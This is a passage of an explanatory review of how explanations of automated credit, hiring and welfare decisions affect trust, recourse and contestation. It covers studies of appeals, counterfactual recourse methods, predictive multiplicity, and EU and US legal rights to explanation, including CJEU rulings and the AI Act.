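| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These changes are sizeable, but the midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant still leaned towards an appeal after reading an explanation.

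Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, believes that explanations help people understand how the AI works and also signal that the court respects their need to understand. The figures in the press release fit the idea of respect better than the idea of understanding. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship. The two explanations gave people different information, one about the system in general and the other about the recommendation, but they reduced the wish to appeal by almost the same amount. If the content had been decisive, the difference would probably have been larger. The release mentions no test of what participants had understood and no group that received an explanation with no real information.

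Other evidence suggests that trust and understanding are not always related. In the admissions experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that people who understood the algorithm better did not trust it more or less than others.

Respect is a legitimate reason to explain a decision. Fewer appeals are not bad in themselves, since a person with a hopeless case saves time, money and worry by dropping it. But we cannot tell from the total number of appeals whether people saw that the decision was right or merely stopped objecting.

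Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank refuses 100 people and 20 of the refusals are based on a mistake in the applicant's file. Without an explanation, half of the 100 appeal. The bank then tries two different letters.

| | Appeals against the 20 mistaken refusals | Appeals against the 80 correct refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Letter A | 8 | 32 | 40 |
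| Letter B | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Both letters reduce appeals by a fifth. Letter A makes everyone equally less likely to appeal, so two more people with a good case give up. Letter B shows applicants the data that the bank used. Most of those with a mistake in their file notice it, and many of the others see that their file is correct. A useful measure would therefore be the difference between two proportions:

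$$D = P(\text{appeal} \mid \text{decision wrong}) - P(\text{appeal} \mid \text{decision right})$$

For Letter A, $D$ is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, the same as with no explanation. For Letter B, it is 0.90 − 0.275 = 0.625. An explanation that helps people understand their own case should raise $D$, whatever its effect on the total. The published averages are compatible with either letter. To measure $D$, the Dublin researchers would have needed to give some participants a ruling with a mistake they could find.

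Explanations sometimes lead people to challenge a system rather than reassuring them. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, participants who received explanations thought the organisation had informed them more fairly, but the explanations alone did not lead them to question the decision process as a whole. In the other, counterfactual explanations revealed inconsistencies in how the system worked, which led participants to challenge it. Explanations of a faulty system should prompt such challenges, but an organisation that wants fewer complaints has a reason to choose the kind used in the first study.

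The choice of explanation style may be hard for any individual to notice, because a refused applicant usually gets only one letter and cannot compare styles. When Binns and colleagues gave each of 325 online participants only one style of explanation, or none, the style made almost no difference to how fair they found the decisions. In a second study, 65 people saw four refusals of the same imaginary person, each explained in a different style. This time the style affected most of their judgements. Explanations that described a similar past customer did worst, especially compared with those that said what would have changed the result.

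### People who had lived through a decision

Almost all the evidence on trust and appeals comes from people responding to imagined decisions. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their cases had no consequences for the participants, who could not ask for a human review or lodge an appeal. Only a quarter of the people in their larger online study had ever applied for a loan. Ticking a box to say that one would appeal is much easier than making a real appeal, which takes time, paperwork and some confidence that it is worth the trouble.

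*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines real decisions made without algorithms, on applications for land and housing schemes near Chennai in India and for affordable housing around Boston in the United States. The 44 interviewees included applicants, the staff who run the schemes, and lawyers, social workers and charity workers who help people apply, according to the researchers' summary, Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*. People needed clear information about a refusal to challenge it, but that was not enough. They also depended on someone who would stay with the case and help them through the process, often from the first application onwards.

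The researchers also cite studies of vulnerable people whose loans, job applications or medical diagnoses actually depended on AI. These people tended to see the AI as an authority and to feel indebted or obliged more than sceptical or wronged. A borrower who feels this way may not appeal a mistaken refusal even if the letter is clear, so anyone who judged satisfaction by counting appeals would wrongly record her as satisfied.

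Advisers see many such cases and have their own views on what an explanation should contain. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026), social counsellors helped design a screen for understanding and challenging the output of a system that detects welfare fraud. They prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel on reading them. Even if a chart of what contributed to a fraud score is faithful to the model, the person it describes may read it as a list of accusations.

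## Can an explanation help someone change or overturn a decision?

An applicant who is refused a loan might use an explanation for recourse, to get a better decision next time, or for contestation, to overturn this one. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse succeeds when the applicant becomes someone who will repay and the bank approves her. Successful contestation changes only the bank's decision, because she would have repaid all along.

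### Advice for the next application

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations partly for recourse, so that an applicant could judge whether a pay rise made it worth applying again. But their search for these explanations did not check whether a person could make the suggested change, so it could suggest being a different age or race.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, added this check. Their program takes the model as fixed and solves

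$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1$$

where $x$ is the person's file, $a$ is the change to it and $+1$ means approval. The set $A(x)$ contains only feasible changes. It leaves age alone, lets people gain a doctorate but not lose one, and rules out half a credit card. The program either finds the cheapest change that works or proves that none exists. An ordinary search for counterfactuals cannot prove this, because a workable change may exist even if the search misses it. The guarantee covers only linear models, however, and many lenders use more complex ones.

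Ustun and colleagues measured, in percentiles, how much a person must change to get a different decision. A score of 0.25 means that any successful plan must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for instance from an income above that of 40 per cent of people to one above that of 65 per cent.

A model that uses few features may be easier to read, but it can leave people with no way to reverse a decision. Researchers used records of 30,000 credit card customers to train a series of linear models with increasingly heavy penalties for using many features. The models were almost equally accurate. Everyone refused under the lightly penalised models had some way to reverse the decision, but under the heavily penalised ones some people had none. For those who still had a way, the median score for how difficult it would be rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether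 someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which no later behaviour can change. A lender could replace it with a feature that records only recent defaults.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on the Give Me Some Credit data without people under 35, because real credit records often contain too few young adults. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them.

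These results depend on which changes someone has listed as feasible. In the second experiment, every feature could change except age and number of dependants. As a result, one list of changes for a 28-year-old included going from zero to one payment 60 to 89 days late, which is advice no lender could put in a letter.

### One change brings others

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people change features only indirectly, through actions such as finding a new job, and that one action may alter several features.

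Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and two points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points.

| | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant now | €36,000 | 4 | 44 |
| The bank's advice: earn €6,000 more | €42,000 | 4 | 50 |
| She takes a new job at €42,000 | €42,000 | 0 | 42 |
| She stays two years and gets a €2,000 rise | €38,000 | 6 | 50 |

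If she follows the advice by changing employers, she ends up with fewer points than she started with, though a much smaller rise is enough if she stays where she is. She may not know that the bank counts years in the job, because a short explanation leaves out the features that do not need to change. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own lists and suggest telling people which other features must stay the same, or recommending a slightly larger change as a safety margin.

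Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a more ambitious remedy by Karimi and colleagues, who search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the altered file closest to the original. They use a causal model to predict everything each action would change. In the example, the model would need a rule that starting a new job resets the years in the job to zero. That rule is obvious, but others, such as how a higher income affects savings, are not, and loan records mostly show which features occur together rather than which ones cause others to change.

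The bank also does not know how a change would affect a particular person's life. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job, for example, will not stay in her old one to get a loan. To tailor its advice, the bank would have to ask about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the bank would be invading her privacy to respect her autonomy. If it does not ask, it has to decide for her which change to recommend. The bank also chooses which loan the advice is for. Advice on qualifying for a high-interest loan may be more profitable for the bank, and she may never learn that other changes would have got her a cheaper one.

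### Advice that expires

Lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession. Barocas and colleagues add that the advice itself can make retraining necessary, if so many borrowers follow it that the patterns in the data change. Suppose the bank in the example raises its pass mark to 53 while the applicant is waiting for her pay rise. She returns after two years with the 50 points she needed under the old rule, and the bank refuses her again.

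Wachter and colleagues suggest two ways to protect refused loan applicants from later changes to a bank's model. The bank could keep using the old model for people it has already refused, or it could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Both shift the risk from the applicant to the bank, which might then have to lend to people it now expects to default. A bank would therefore probably keep the period short, which would not help people whose changes take years.

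In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects even to advice that is accurate and lasting. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. Parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to examine why the change should matter. The advice would help them get what they want, but it would also increase the state's power over them. Social workers set conditions too, but parents can argue with them. Pamuk also objects that such advice makes individuals responsible for the outcome, which is especially unfair if the original decision was wrong.

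### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the bank's actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, which relies on the values on file and the model's estimate, with two others about the same applicant $i$:

$$d^*(i) = y^{(i)} \qquad d(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The normatively correct decision, $d^*$, depends on whether the applicant would actually repay ($y^{(i)} = 1$ if she would). The epistemically correct decision, $d$, is the one the bank would make if it had the right values for its chosen features and knew the true probability of repayment. If an applicant would repay but her true probability of repayment is 0.71, a bank with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.80 is epistemically correct but normatively wrong to refuse her.

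Both standards take the bank's aims and threshold for granted. The applicant only has to show that the bank has misjudged her by its own criteria, without persuading it to accept more risk. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court. They rank four claims she could make, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | Claim | Evidence for it |
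|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Overruling evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justify approval | Incorrect feature values; predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gets the decision wrong for her or someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
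| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### An error somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could challenge a model by comparing an explanation of it with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on the German credit data. A model rejects an applicant who wants to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The explanation method LIME also gives loan size a positive weight, contrary to the intuition that asking for more money makes someone a riskier borrower.

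Two almost identical applications should get the same answer, so the model has made a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 marks, in which case the refusal was right.

For example, suppose each applicant has a feature $x$ that equals her true probability of repaying, the bank's threshold for approval is 0.5, and the model estimates the probability as $2x$ for anyone with $x$ below 0.5. An applicant with $x = 0.20$ gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. A similar applicant with $x = 0.26$ gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant could correctly point to the second as proof of inconsistency. But the second has only a 26 per cent chance of repaying, so the bank should have refused them both.

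LIME supports an even weaker claim. Suppose the same model estimates the probability as $2 - 2x$ for everyone else, so that its estimate falls as the true probability rises from 0.5 upwards. For an applicant with $x = 0.60$, LIME would correctly show a negative slope, which is the wrong sign. But the estimated and true probabilities are both above 0.5 for everyone near her, so all their decisions are right. Anchors have a similar limit, because a rule that refuses a whole group may be wrong for some members but right for a particular applicant.

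The intuition can also be mistaken. A bank may have good reason to approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who is too young to take out a loan.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The two-feature loan model has a threshold of 0.5, and someone with savings and a high income should score 0.8. Suppose a clerk has recorded such an applicant's income as low, so she scores 0.3 and the lender refuses her.

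Against an evenly mixed reference group, her SHAP values are −0.225 for income and +0.075 for savings, the same as for an applicant whose income really is low. She can tell from these values that income is the problem, but not whether the file is wrong or the lender expects a higher income than hers. If the lender shows her that it has €1,400 a month on file, she can compare this with her payslip for €2,400. Once the lender corrects the entry and runs the model again, she scores 0.8.

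A counterfactual explanation could also have alerted her, if it had given €2,300 as an income that would have been enough. Huang and Grote give a similar example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that her real ratio already qualifies. But the explanation might just as well be about another feature, so they conclude that showing people their records is easier and more reliable. Counterfactuals are more useful when an organisation holds tens of thousands of items about someone because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, they can show that person which items are worth checking.

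Correcting a mistake in the file does not always change the outcome. If the lender had overlooked the savings of someone with a low income, correcting the entry would raise the score only from 0.2 to 0.3. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to run the model with different values. If the correct values reverse the decision, the lender would struggle to defend its refusal without casting doubt on its model.

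Their second kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models can decide the same person's case differently. If every past borrower with a high income had savings and no others did, a model that uses only income and one that uses only savings could score them all identically. Then someone with a high income and no savings applies. The first model gives her 0.8 and the second 0.2, and nothing in the data shows which is right. If the lender uses the second model, it will refuse her and truthfully tell her that the reason was her lack of savings, but she will not find out that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

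To reveal such cases, Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders train many models by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random starting point, and tell the applicant how many would have approved her. If the share is $q$, and the lender has no reason to think its own model better than the others, then

$$P(\text{the decision is epistemically wrong}) \ge \min(q,\ 1-q)$$

Suppose 30 of 100 models approve her. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. This is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weaker one than a wrong entry in her file, because most of the models still refuse her. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right either, since they all learned from the same data.

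The third kind of evidence is facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts and a version history, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they would change the epistemically correct decision. They appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. They also offer a proof that if the bank knew the true probabilities, considering more evidence would never increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

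That proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.80 approves a group of people who each have a 0.85 probability of repaying. Fifteen per cent of these decisions are wrong. New evidence divides the group into two halves, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75. The bank now refuses the second half, although three-quarters of them would have repaid, and 40 per cent of its decisions are wrong. Its average loss still falls. A threshold of 0.80 suits a bank that loses four times as much from a default as from turning away a good borrower. If turning away a good borrower counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per decision falls from 0.60 to 0.475. More evidence therefore improves decisions by the bank's standard, but it can also lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

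An applicant will usually submit only evidence in her favour, so the practical problem is how to assess it. The bank has no model that accounts for a job contract, so someone on its staff has to judge how much weight to give the contract, and the applicant has to explain why it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation.

### Review or reversal?

Huang and Grote see more use for counterfactuals in contestation, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The applicant who would have been approved had he or she asked for 38 marks more cannot prove that the refusal was wrong, but has a good case for asking a person to look at it. The two papers largely agree about what a counterfactual can prove in errors of this kind.

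An explanation that reveals discrimination, such as "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview", is about the decision in question rather than an error somewhere nearby, and may be enough by itself to contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside, so their conclusion about explanation methods does not cover them.

Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination rarely help with recourse. A program like the one by Ustun and colleagues leaves race unchanged because nobody can change it. A lender that sent applicants only feasible advice could therefore hide that its decisions depended on race. Barocas and colleagues warn that such advice could even persuade people that the outcome had been under their control.

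Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. Huang and Grote imagine a model that would not have interviewed an applicant if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have if she had been a white man. With $n$ yes-or-no characteristics, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 31 for five.

Even the right counterfactual may be only part of the case someone needs to challenge a decision. One discrimination lawsuit concerned Kyle Behm, an American job-seeker with bipolar disorder whom employers' software had rejected for low-skilled service jobs based on personality tests. Huang and Grote point out that he would have needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness had affected the results and had no bearing on the work.

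In another example, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the usual pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual shows him which extra evidence to present. But he would need to know a lot to make this argument well, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

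Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the organisation is rarely enough. They propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the subject. They would limit the number of questions because outsiders could use many answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers would make the process more expensive.

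### Testing an opponent's model

*Beyond Explanation* presents a similar idea as a legal right. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made it, and could then try up to 50 altered versions of their file. In the paper's example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though the result would not automatically reverse the decision.

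The paper supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who had obtained some evidence of how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Settlements of $50,000 or more counted as successes. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no other evidence lost, so detailed explanations did not seem to help.

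These figures cannot show that access to evidence helps people win cases. As the paper acknowledges, lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. In borderline cases, the researcher, who classified the cases alone, counted people as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, but being able to make such claims is also a sign of a strong case. The figures also don't test the proposed right itself, which does not yet exist.

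A lender in a dispute may pick whichever explanation suits it, and an outside examiner cannot solve this by checking the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a check can show at most that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and many different explanations may pass.

The same suspicion applies to other evidence from the lender. The lender could pick comparison models that all agree with its own, or answer test queries with a more acceptable model than the one it uses for real applicants. *Beyond Explanation* compares the second trick to cheating in emissions tests and recommends unannounced audits and penalties. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender sincerely wants to meet its own standards, and leave open who should provide the evidence when it does not. An incorrect income figure is harder to disguise, because the applicant can check it against her own payslips.

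Bordt and colleagues argue that a society unwilling to leave lenders any discretion would have to ban black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Lenders could then no longer choose between competing post-hoc explanations, but an applicant would still need to see her file to find a mistake in it.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand and respond to decisions that affect their prospects. As Huang and Grote present her view, this includes navigating society's rules to reach one's goals and contesting decisions. Vredenburgh does not expect people to do this alone, and she suggests case workers to help them.

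Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, reply that this interest cannot by itself support a general right. To help with self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where nobody can fix the criteria in advance. For instance, an employer filling a new kind of post may recognise a promising candidate from a combination of signs nobody could have listed beforehand. If the employer could use only reasons that an outsider can check, it might rely on exam grades and years of experience, and choose worse candidates. Cordasco and Véliz accept that organisations sometimes owe people a full explanation, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

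Their reply is most convincing against a right to a full account of the reasons for every decision, and much less so against a right to see one's file and have mistakes in it corrected. The bank can correct the figures and still keep its complex model, and its decisions should become more accurate.

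## What does the law require affected people to be told?

A person turned down by a lender in the European Union has several legal rights to an explanation, which apply in different circumstances and cover different information. American law entitles rejected applicants to less detail, but it requires the lender to write to them whether or not they ask.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person state their view, obtain human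 intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" once seemed to leave a large gap. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts how a German lender refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. The man asked about the logic behind the score and wanted his data erased. But SCHUFA had only calculated the score, and the lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If the lender's refusal were the only decision that counted, the law would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, even though only SCHUFA could.

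The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). A lender that rejects almost everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether a lender does so if its staff study each file and approve half of those people. The judgment also left open how much the agency has to explain, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* by the law firm Arthur Cox.

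### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give CK, an Austrian customer, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets protected it from having to say more. It had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing further, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already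 complied.

CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The court also noticed that the information the agency had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment the phone operator received had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It asked the CJEU whether the law entitled her to enough information to check whether what the agency had told her was true.

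The CJEU began by comparing how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The German and English words can mean that information is easy to understand or that it is valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that a person can demand a concise, easily understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

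The ruling also settled a dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a decision. The GDPR mentions this right only in recital 71, part of its preamble, which is not binding by itself. In 2017 the researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no such right. The CJEU used the recital to interpret Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation". Its main reason was that people cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand why it went against them.

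### Why the algorithm is not enough

The expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to hand over the mathematical formula, among other things. The CJEU held that an organisation cannot satisfy the duty just by providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it.

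| What the expert thought CK needed | How the CJEU's judgment bears on it |
|---|---|
| The personal data that went into her score | She must be able to understand which data the agency used, and can obtain the data themselves through her general right of access |
| The formula | Not a sufficient explanation by itself |
| The value she received for each factor | No specific ruling |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | No specific ruling |
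| Scores produced by the same rule over twelve months, to check the rest | If they contain other people's data, an authority or court must see them first and decide how much she gets |

The judges did not draw up a list of their own, but they suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. The judges were advising one court about one kind of profiling, so their suggestion does not mean that every counterfactual explanation is enough.

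The agency also had to explain why the two assessments contradicted each other. If the real assessment had found CK not creditworthy, she could ask how it had reached that result, and the "equal weighting" explanation of the favourable score did not answer that question.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law said that people generally had no right of access if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests have to be weighed in each case. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

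An organisation can therefore no longer end the dispute by saying that its formula is secret, but the person may never see the formula. A judge or official who does see it can check whether the organisation's explanation is true, which they could not do from a letter alone. This process takes time. When the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years had passed since the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour, and the Vienna court still had to apply the judgment to her case.

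### Three European rights compared

The GDPR right covers many kinds of decisions, but usually only those in which no person played a real part. Two newer laws drop that condition. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, and EU countries must apply their national versions of it from 20 November 2026. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a right to explanation in Article 86 (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

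| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Assessments of whether a consumer can repay, if they involve automated processing of personal data | Those based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
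| If an employee made the final decision | Not covered, unless the employee relied strongly on an automated score | Covered | Covered |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data, which may be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it actually applied to her data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
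| What else she can demand | Under Article 22, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | A chance to state her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | Nothing further under this article |

All three explanations depend on a request, so people need to know they can make one. The credit directive requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the consumer without delay if it used automated processing, and to inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

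For the woman who wants a €10,000 loan, the directive is probably the most useful of the three. It applies even if a loan officer signed the refusal, so she doesn't have to show how strongly the officer relied on the score. It also entitles her to both an explanation and a review of her case.

Article 86 matters more outside lending. The high-risk systems it covers include those that employers use to select applicants and those that public agencies use to decide on benefits. It does not cover AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, so many patients cannot rely on it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. After the judgment in CK's case, Article 86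 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person takes part. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a software ranking, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) but could have one under Article 86.

The phrase "main elements of the decision" is vague, and organisations will want to read it narrowly. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a broad reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says an explanation should let consumers recognise a violation of their rights, and should include the purpose of the system and the specific data used. BEUC is a campaigning organisation, and courts may not adopt its position.

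### Has the EU postponed the right in Article 86?

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act, but only within Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover how to classify, build and run high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the list includes credit assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists both the general and amended dates.

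The law as written already gives people this right, but two other provisions make it uncertain in practice. Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk". A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that rule applies. Its opponent could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to the list, and that the legislators would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it.

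The other provision, the amended Article 111, applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design of its present model. Whether a refused applicant gets an explanation could then depend on whether retraining the model on new borrowers counts as a significant change in design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems intended for their use comply with the Act, however old those systems are.

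### Has the EU weakened the GDPR right?

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including a rewritten Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of these changes is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament was due to agree its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the two then have to negotiate.

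In its earlier *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi reported that the Council's text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. That was an early draft, and Parliament may want something different. For now, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU interpreted them.

### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, before machine learning was used to assess loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It cannot merely say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

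A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a credit report. A shortened notice, with invented details, might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a $10,000 loan. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Excessive obligations in relation to income
> - Length of employment
> - Delinquent credit obligations
>
> We used a report from Example Credit Bureau, which did not make this decision and cannot explain it. Your credit score was 612, on a scale from 300 to 850. You may request a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute any information that is wrong.

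The real notice would also tell her how to contact the bureau, what had hurt her credit score and which agency enforces the law against credit discrimination.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency in Europe has to explain its score if the score largely determines the outcome. In the United States, the notice instead refers the applicant to the lender for its reasons and to the credit bureau for a free copy of her report. The report is arguably the most useful part, since she can compare it with her own records and dispute mistakes.

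The reasons a lender gives can contain very little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of employment" without saying whether the period was too short. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it does not have to explain the connection. If a lender's model penalises applications made after midnight, and that was a main reason for the decision, the lender would have to give the time of the application as a reason but would not have to explain why it mattered.

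The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons from a points score. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The two comparisons can produce different reasons.

| | Income | Years in job |
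|---|---|---|
| Her points | 10 | 6 |
| Average for all applicants | 14 | 12 |
| Her shortfall | 4 | 6 |
| Average for those who just passed | 20 | 13 |
| Her shortfall | 10 | 7 |

Her main problem is her time in the job when she is compared with all applicants, but her income when she is compared with those who just passed. So regulators had written the choice of reference group into the rules decades before SHAP existed. For a simple points card, the shortfalls equal the SHAP values for the same reference group with the sign reversed. The letter can mention both factors when there are only two, but when there are thirty and room for about four reasons, the choice of reference group determines which factors the letter leaves out.

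The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders cannot use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they cannot pick the nearest phrase from the government's sample form if that isn't the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped should not just write "purchasing history". A circular is only the regulator's interpretation, and a later director can withdraw it. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies whatever the Bureau's guidance is.

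### Beyond credit in Colorado and Britain

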